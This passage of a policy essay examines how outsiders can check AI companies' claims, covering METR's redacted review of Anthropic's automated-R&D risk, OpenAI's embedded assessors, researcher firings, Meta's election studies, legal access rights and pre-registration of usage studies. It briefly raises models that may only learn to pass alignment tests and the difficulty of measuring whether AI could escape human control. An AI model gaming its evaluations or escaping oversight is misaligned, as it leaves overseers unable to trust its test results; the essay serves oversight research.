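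Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because one of the risks METR was assessing is that AI development will speed up too much. But removing the information leaves readers with a conclusion they can't test. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

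The public still learned something new from METR's access. Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the estimate but sounded more certain than the private report.

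The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

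Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies, and to the research centre where METR works alongside some of them. METR discloses both. Gyges also argues that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal powers that don't depend on the bank's consent.

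The published disagreements are good evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes, but they don't resolve the point about withdrawal. METR studies Claude Code through the usage pilot, has staff inside Anthropic, and received access from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Because METR relies this much on companies' cooperation, it has a lot to lose from a serious falling-out with them.

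Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. A firm that invests that much alongside the company it assesses has a financial reason to keep the relationship going.

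Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor can verify a claim when everyone agrees how to test it, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public so that a wider group of experts can debate it. METR's November assessment supports this view, since staff at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

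OpenAI followed in November 2026 with agreements covering four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. A delayed report can be useless if OpenAI has already released the model, so each report should state how long OpenAI held it back.

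| Programme | What outsiders can see | What the company can do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage pilot | Counts and descriptions of groups | Redact data and review write-ups on four grounds |
| OpenAI's exchange | Approved usage data, but no conversations | Review findings, including for "appropriate context" |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Redact non-public information, but not veto the report |
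| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

A month earlier, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

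Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Either way, employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, who need candid staff to tell them which documents to ask for. A company could reduce this problem by publishing rules on what its staff may share with evaluators, and by letting evaluators report any dismissal connected with the evaluation.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

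The closest precedent for supervised access to usage data comes from social media. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, let 17 outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics, who took no money from the company. They had the final say over the content of the papers, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. Meta's employees handled the raw data and ran the analyses.

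The team could run experiments that no outsider could have run alone. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them. For three months, randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part saw the newest posts first instead of Facebook's usual algorithmic feed. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't change measurably.

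The academics had also invited Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison to observe the project. In *Independence by permission* (2023), Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but argued that the project should not be a model for later collaborations because the academics' work was independent only because Meta allowed it to be. Meta's staff knew what data the company held and how its systems worked, and the academics often had to rely on them to find out what they could ask for.

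A later dispute showed how this can affect a result. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The changes came during the experiment and reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, which the experiment used as its comparison. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation better than it does.

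The experiment still measured the effect of switching feeds *during those months*, but the result may not apply to other times. AI companies change their products at least as often, for example by releasing a new model or switching some conversations to a more careful one. Outside researchers should therefore receive a dated list of changes made to the product during their study and publish it with their results. The list would be especially useful for METR's comparison of Claude models, because a new feature launched in the same week as a model could also save users time.

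Meta's project went further than the AI companies have in one respect. It placed de-identified data and code in an archive at the University of Michigan, where approved researchers can apply to check the findings. This opens some of the original academics' work to researchers outside the collaboration.

### A dataset that left out half the users

Supervised access can also fail because the company supplies the wrong data. Through a partnership called Social Science One, Facebook had given researchers a large dataset on the links people shared and viewed. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that its figures didn't match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. As Alba (2021) reported in the *New York Times*, the dataset left out about half of Facebook's US users. It included only those who had engaged with enough political pages for the company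 to estimate their political leanings.

Facebook called this a technical error and apologised. Researchers who had already used the data for studies of misinformation had to reconsider their US results. The data left out the less political half of users, so it could make Americans look more interested in politics than they were. A larger sample from the same dataset would have had the same fault.

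Giglietto could find the error because Facebook had released overlapping figures for a different purpose. Outsiders can try the same approach with Anthropic, whose pilot data and Economic Index both cover Claude.ai in the spring of 2026. A large difference between them in the share of coding conversations would need an explanation. Comparing the two could reveal a sampling mistake, but not a classifier error that affected both.

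### How economics journals check confidential data

Economists often use tax records, medical files or company data that they can't publish. The American Economic Association, which publishes several leading journals, normally requires authors to provide their data and code, and its data editor's team checks that the code produces the published results. Authors with confidential data must still publish their code and explain how others can apply for access to the data. They must also keep the data for at least five years and give reasonable help to people who want to repeat the work.

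If the data editor's team can't get access, it can ask someone who has access to run the code. In France, an agency called cascad offers this service. Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues (2019) explain the method in *Certify reproducibility with confidential data*. A reviewer enters the secure system that holds the data, runs the authors' code, compares the output with the tables in the paper, and issues a certificate. Readers learn whether the results match, and the data never leave the system.

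An AI company could arrange the same check for its usage studies. The reviewer would need a frozen copy of the sample along with the rest of the pipeline, and the certificate would have to state how much difference between runs the reviewer accepted. One reviewer could probably check a study in days, because software does most of the work.

Keeping conversations for five years would create a privacy risk and might break a promise to delete them. A company could instead keep only the label that the classifier gave each conversation. A reviewer could then repeat the filtering by label, counting and grouping into larger categories, but not the classification. The reviewer would have to check the classification before the company deleted the text.

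Running the same code on the same data also repeats any mistake in the labels. If the classifier counts students' homework as paid work, the reviewer will get the same wrong share of paid work as the company. A certificate would be more informative if the reviewer also had people label a random sample of conversations from users who had agreed to this. Some users would refuse, so the reviewer should report how many did and compare the topics and languages of those who agreed with those of users who refused.

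### Legal rights of access

All the arrangements above depend on a company's consent or on a journal's power to reject a paper. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead gives researchers a legal right of access. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large".

Researchers apply to a national regulator, not to the company. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide suitable data. The regulator decides, so the company can't turn down a qualified researcher because it dislikes the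 question.

It is less clear whether Article 40 applies to chatbots, because a chatbot may not meet the Act's definition of a platform or a search engine. The case for applying it is strongest for AI features inside services the Commission has already designated, such as AI Mode in Google's search engine. ChatGPT can also search the web, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of that feature for the six months to September 2025. That is well above the threshold for designation, but designating only the search feature might not cover conversations about a job or an illness.

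The right is also limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU and on measures to reduce them. These risks include serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being, so a study of how a chatbot treats users in distress would probably qualify. A study of how much office work people hand over to AI would be much less likely to qualify, because the Act doesn't list effects on jobs among the risks.

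The EU's AI Act gives the regulator, the AI Office, access to the models themselves. The Office can evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to help. That could settle a dispute about a safety test, but the Act doesn't give other researchers a right to see the evidence.

In the United States, a bill called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators would answer Gyges's objection that a company can withdraw access whenever it likes. For outsiders to check the findings, the law would also have to specify what the evaluators must publish. Otherwise the public could again receive a conclusion without the evidence.

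The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which US senators first introduced in 2021, would have required social media companies to provide data to research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. Congress could write a version for AI that covers economic questions as well as safety.

Other proposals also don't require a company to hand over any records. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) want companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, had asked Facebook for a similar promise in 2018. Such a promise would help people who test a chatbot's behaviour, but it wouldn't let them find out how often the same behaviour occurs among ordinary users.

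Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send questions to a model will miss faults they could find by examining its internal workings, its training data and the company's own test results.

Users can also give researchers their own conversations. EU data protection law lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and chatbot companies offer tools for downloading past chats. Researchers don't need the company's permission to invite people to donate these files. They can then run the company's published instructions on the files and count the mistakes.

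## Does pre-registration work when the company holds the data?

A reviewer who reruns a company's code can confirm that it produces the published figures, but can't tell whether the company calculated others and left them out. Pre-registration is meant to make such omissions detectable. Before researchers see any results, they file a dated plan with a public registry such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework. The plan states their hypotheses, the source and size of the sample, what they will exclude, the main outcome, and the statistical test. Readers can later compare the plan with the paper.

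In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

Both practices address two problems. Researchers can choose their analysis after seeing which one gives an interesting result, and they or their employer can leave unwelcome results unpublished.

### How choosing afterwards creates findings

Suppose a company compares heavy and light users of its chatbot on twenty unrelated measures, and the two groups don't really differ on any of them. Each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference. The chance that all twenty do so is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If the company publishes only one false positive, readers see a single test that was significant at the usual level.

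If a plan listed all twenty tests, readers could correct for them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, the threshold becomes 0.25%, which brings the chance of at least one false positive back to about 5%.

Unpublished results cause a similar distortion across studies. Suppose an AI tool has no effect on productivity, and many teams measure its effect with a standard error of two percentage points. If they publish only statistically significant gains, about one study in 40 will appear, and the published gains will average 4.7 points, even if each paper is accurate about its own data.

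### What registration has changed in other sciences

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US trials of treatments for heart disease. Registration began to spread around 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since ordinary care also improved, which made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

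*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may use registered reports for riskier ideas, but that probably doesn't account for such a large gap.

A pre-registered plan is weaker without a journal's commitment, partly because researchers often depart from it. In *Comparing Dream to Reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes and colleagues checked 27 psychology studies that had earned a badge for pre-registration. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the rest, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none.

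Pre-registration also needs to be detailed. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) found that in economics experiments, registration alone made no detectable difference to signs of selective analysis, but a full analysis plan reduced them. An AI company that registered only a title and a topic would therefore give readers little protection against selective analysis.

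### A registered trial of AI in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work similar to making a virus. For eight weeks, 77 people could use AI models and the internet, while 76 could use only the internet. The researchers registered the trial before it began. They registered a detailed statistical plan later, but before the analysts knew who was in which group.

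The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), and five in the other group (6.6%). The researchers disclosed several changes along the way:

| Change | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Added an easier standard for moving on from the pipetting task | Second day | Few people were passing |
| Cut the DNA yield required in the assembly task from 5 to 1 microgram | Before anyone submitted a sample | The laboratory kits had limited capacity |
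| Cut the virus concentration required for success by 80% | After the trial, before unblinding | Participants had received little DNA to work with |
| Replaced the statistical test for the main outcome | Before unblinding | Too few people succeeded for the original test to be reliable |

The researchers changed the virus standard after the trial had ended, which would normally be a warning sign. But they didn't know which group each result came from, so they couldn't pick a standard that favoured one group.

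The plan also made it harder to promote a more exciting result. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was 80% to 63% (*p* = 0.025). Without a plan, a team could have made the second comparison its headline. That comparison would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the plan's four individual tasks, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125. Hong and colleagues chose not to make this correction because each task measured a different skill.

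Registration couldn't make up for the low number of successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. With only nine successes in total, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. "No significant difference" therefore doesn't mean AI gave no help.

A plan also doesn't control how researchers describe their results to the public. Active Site, the non-profit behind the trial, reported the main result in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, but also described a "positive trend", with the AI group ahead at 16 of 17 steps. The paper counts 21 of 22. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the steps were not independent. Independent coin tosses would put the AI group ahead at 21 or more of 22 steps about once in 180,000 trials, but here the same people took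 part throughout, and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. A few able participants could therefore put their group ahead at nearly every step.

### Trials of developers and chatbot users

Even a simple outcome, such as the time a task takes, leaves room for choice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. The programmers described each task and forecast its length before the flip, so the result of the flip could not affect either.

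The researchers estimated the effect with

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + error

where *T* is the time taken, *AI* is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the forecast for doing the task without AI. The change in time is e<sup>β</sup> − 1, which came to +19%, so AI slowed the programmers down. The programmers had expected it to make them 24% faster. Simply dividing the average times gives +34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be harder.

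*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed the public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average, and 34% without the adjustment for difficulty. The choice of average can also reverse the direction of a result. Lijo constructs an example in which a tool adds 10.5% to the time for a typical task but cuts total hours by 10.4%, because it slows short tasks and speeds up long ones. A pre-registered plan therefore has to name the type of average as well as the outcome.

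Becker and colleagues also disclosed that they had randomly assigned 25 early tasks using a method they later abandoned. Leaving those tasks out gives a slowdown of 20%, so including them hardly changes the result.

In a second trial with 57 developers, fixing the tasks before randomly assigning them wasn't enough to make the results reliable. METR (2026) reports that 30–50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger. It published the estimates and the data anyway, with a warning that they were unreliable. A company with a product to sell might be tempted not to publish such a study.

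The number of comparisons was a bigger issue in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to one of three kinds of conversation. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

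The researchers compared both voice styles with text, and two kinds of conversation with a third, on each of the four outcomes, which makes 16 tests. They also tested whether each difference varied with daily use, which adds 16 more. If none of these effects existed and the 32 tests were independent, there would be an 81% chance of at least one false positive. The tests overlap, so the real chance is different, but the weaker results still warrant caution.

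A Bonferroni correction for 32 tests sets the significance threshold at about 0.0016. The finding that voice users became less dependent on the chatbot than text users meets it (*p* = 0.0002 for one voice and below 0.0001 for the other), but the finding that personal conversations made people lonelier (*p* = 0.02) does not. Researchers can justify a less strict threshold for one outcome if they name it as the main one in advance.

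The main comparisons also held daily use constant, even though people talked longer to the voice versions. If an engaging voice makes people lonelier by keeping them talking, this adjustment hides part of the harm. Analysts could defend either including or omitting the adjustment, so a plan should specify the choice.

Pre-registration doesn't show whether a correlation is causal. Fang and colleagues found that heavier users ended the study lonelier, even after allowing for how lonely they were at the start. But people chose how long to chat, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use.

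### Why usage studies are harder to register

A company that tests its own model creates the data during the test, so it can register a safety test much as scientists register a trial. Lijo did something similar on a small scale by writing down predictions about how an AI reviewer would check another model's work. Lijo predicted that the reviewer would check gradually more as the stated error rate rose, but it tended to check everything or nothing. Because the prediction was already on record, readers can see that it was partly wrong.

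With usage data, the company may know the answer before it writes the plan. Product teams monitor chatbot use every day, and outsiders can't tell which figures the researchers have already seen.

Many usage studies also have no hypothesis to test. Anthropic's finding that 57% of use suggested augmentation, for example, is a description. A plan for a descriptive study can still set in advance the categories, the denominator, the minimum group size and the list of tables the company will publish. The company can add other findings later and label them exploratory, which isn't a criticism, since people often discover useful things they weren't looking for.

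Statistical significance is a poor filter for these studies because the samples are large. With 100,000 conversations in each of two groups, the difference between 50% and 50.5% is statistically significant. A company that compares hundreds of occupations could find many real but trivial differences and publicise the ones it likes. The plan should therefore state how large a difference must be to matter.

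Researchers can register studies of existing records if they look at the data in stages. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) compares open-source software before and after the arrival of generative AI. The researchers registered a plan and first examined only the earlier period. Before estimating anything for the later period, they specified in a timestamped amendment how they would compare the two periods and how they would interpret each of three possible outcomes.

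The researchers also published their departures from the plan. For example, they couldn't recover the language data needed for their preferred grouping, so they used an alternative that the plan had already named. An AI company could follow the same steps, but someone independent would have to confirm that its staff hadn't opened the later data early.

### Fixing the method before the data arrive

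The easiest way to show that nobody has seen the data is to register the plan before the conversations take place. If a company files its plan on 1 March for a study of April's conversations, its staff can't have seen the results. They may still be able to guess the results, because usage usually changes slowly, so correctly predicting April's automation share from March's proves little. A stricter test is to predict how a new model will change that share.

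A company should also develop its classifier on one sample and report results from another. Suppose it tries 20 versions of an instruction on 100 hand-labelled conversations, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 87% by luck. On fresh conversations it will probably score about 80%. The company should run the final version once on the second sample and publish that score. If it rewrites the instruction after seeing the score, it needs a third sample.

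A company could copy two more methods from the biology trial. The first is to hide which country, occupation or model version each conversation belongs to while staff settle the definitions, so that nobody can favour a particular result. The second is to choose the validation sample using random numbers published at a pre-registered time, so that staff can't draw several samples and keep the most convenient one. Hong and colleagues assigned people to groups this way, registering the times at which they would use numbers from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a US government service that publishes new random numbers at regular times.

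Once a study becomes a regular series, the definitions need to stay fixed. When the company has to change its classifier, it should run the old and new versions side by side for several months, because the gap between them can change. Take these invented figures for the share of conversations that count as automation:

| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 45% | 46% |
| New classifier | 48% | 50% |

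If the company switched classifiers between June and September without running both in parallel, readers would see a rise from 45% to 50%. The parallel figures show a rise of only one or two points. They also show that the gap between the classifiers has grown, so people should label some of the conversations on which the two disagree. The extra run would be cheap, going by the price Tamkin and colleagues gave.

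Publishing a plan in advance can reveal details that need to stay secret. Anthropic, for example, doesn't disclose its sampling dates until afterwards, to deter people from planting conversations. A company can solve this by first publishing only a hash of the plan, which is a short code that a program computes from the document. Changing even one comma produces a different code. If the company adds a long random string to the plan before computing the hash, outsiders can't practically work out the plan from the code, even by testing guesses. After the study, the company publishes the plan and the string, and anyone can check that they produce the same code.

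A company could cheat by fingerprinting ten plans and revealing only the one that matched the results. To prevent this, it should number the fingerprints, link each one to a named study, and commit to revealing every plan by a set date. The same method would suit safety tests with secret questions, and would partly meet Navaie's call for researchers to publish their protocols at the start.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

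None of these methods helps if a company never publishes the study. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises a WIRED report that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing research on AI's economic harms. At least two people had reportedly left its economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, a co-author of OpenAI's 2025 usage study. According to WIRED's sources, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

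Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI also puts AI into the world, so people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". A spokesperson denied that OpenAI was suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Aaron Chatterji as chief economist.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for managing political crises. This puts the research under an executive with a strong interest in how the public sees the company, though it doesn't prove interference. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left in 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave more freedom to publish as one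 of his reasons, though he still thought OpenAI was an exciting place for many kinds of work.

The complaint and the denial could both be accurate, because a team can publish more papers overall while dropping particular findings. Much of the story rests on anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that OpenAI withheld.

OpenAI has since published some uncomfortable figures. In April 2026, Morningstar reported on a study in which OpenAI's economists put 18% of US jobs, or about 27 million of the 152 million they analyzed, at "relatively higher risk" of elimination in the near term. The economists also argued that many of these jobs were more likely to change or expand than disappear, and Morningstar presented the study as a reply to gloomier forecasts. The study's release is evidence that OpenAI doesn't block all bad news, but outsiders can't tell whether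 the team also produced gloomier, unpublished estimates.

OpenAI's later post, *The “How” and “Why”*, explains how its economists choose their work. Their topics include layoffs, disruption and the distribution of economic power, and they want other researchers to take part. In the post, they don't promise to publish results regardless of the outcome or explain who approves publication.

Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that his company's research gives the world better data even when it reflects badly on AI, according to an article carried by Jewish World Review. In the same article, Chatterji argues for publishing quickly, "while the window for making decisions is still open". Delay is a reasonable objection to registered reports, since a journal can take months to review a plan, but a weak one to filing a dated plan, which should take a few days at most.

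### Could anyone enforce a promise to publish?

Outsiders can notice a missing result only if they know that the study exists. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) used a complete record of the trials run by two US "nudge units", which test small changes to things such as official letters. The average trial raised the share of people who responded by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for similar trials in academic journals. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

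An AI company could keep a public list of studies, with a start date and a due date for each. OpenAI already names the researchers and projects in its programme with outside economists, so anyone can check in a year or two who has published. A list of in-house studies would allow the same check on the company's own team.

The company could still look at the data privately and register a study only if it liked the answer. To catch this, an independent evaluator would need the log of classifier runs on private conversations. The evaluator could then ask about any large analysis missing from the public list.

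A promise to publish the same tables every quarter is easier to keep and to check than a promise to publish everything. For example, readers would notice if the automation share disappeared from the Economic Index. Publishing everything would be unworkable because staff query usage data all the time for ordinary product decisions.

Contracts can make such a promise easier to enforce. Outside partners with a written right to publish, such as those in Anthropic's pilot, can object if the company breaks the agreement, whereas a promise in a blog post probably gives nobody a right to sue. A company could also arrange for a university to receive the aggregate results of the company's own studies as soon as the analysis finishes and release them on a fixed date. The agreement would need narrow exceptions for privacy and dangerous information, and the university should publish the reason whenever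 the company used an exception.

Even a legal duty to publish needs someone to enforce it. US law requires many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, usually within a year of completion, and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all, yet the government had not fined anyone. The researchers' group runs a public website that names overdue trials and their sponsors. Outsiders could build a similar tracker for AI companies' studies if the companies registered them first.
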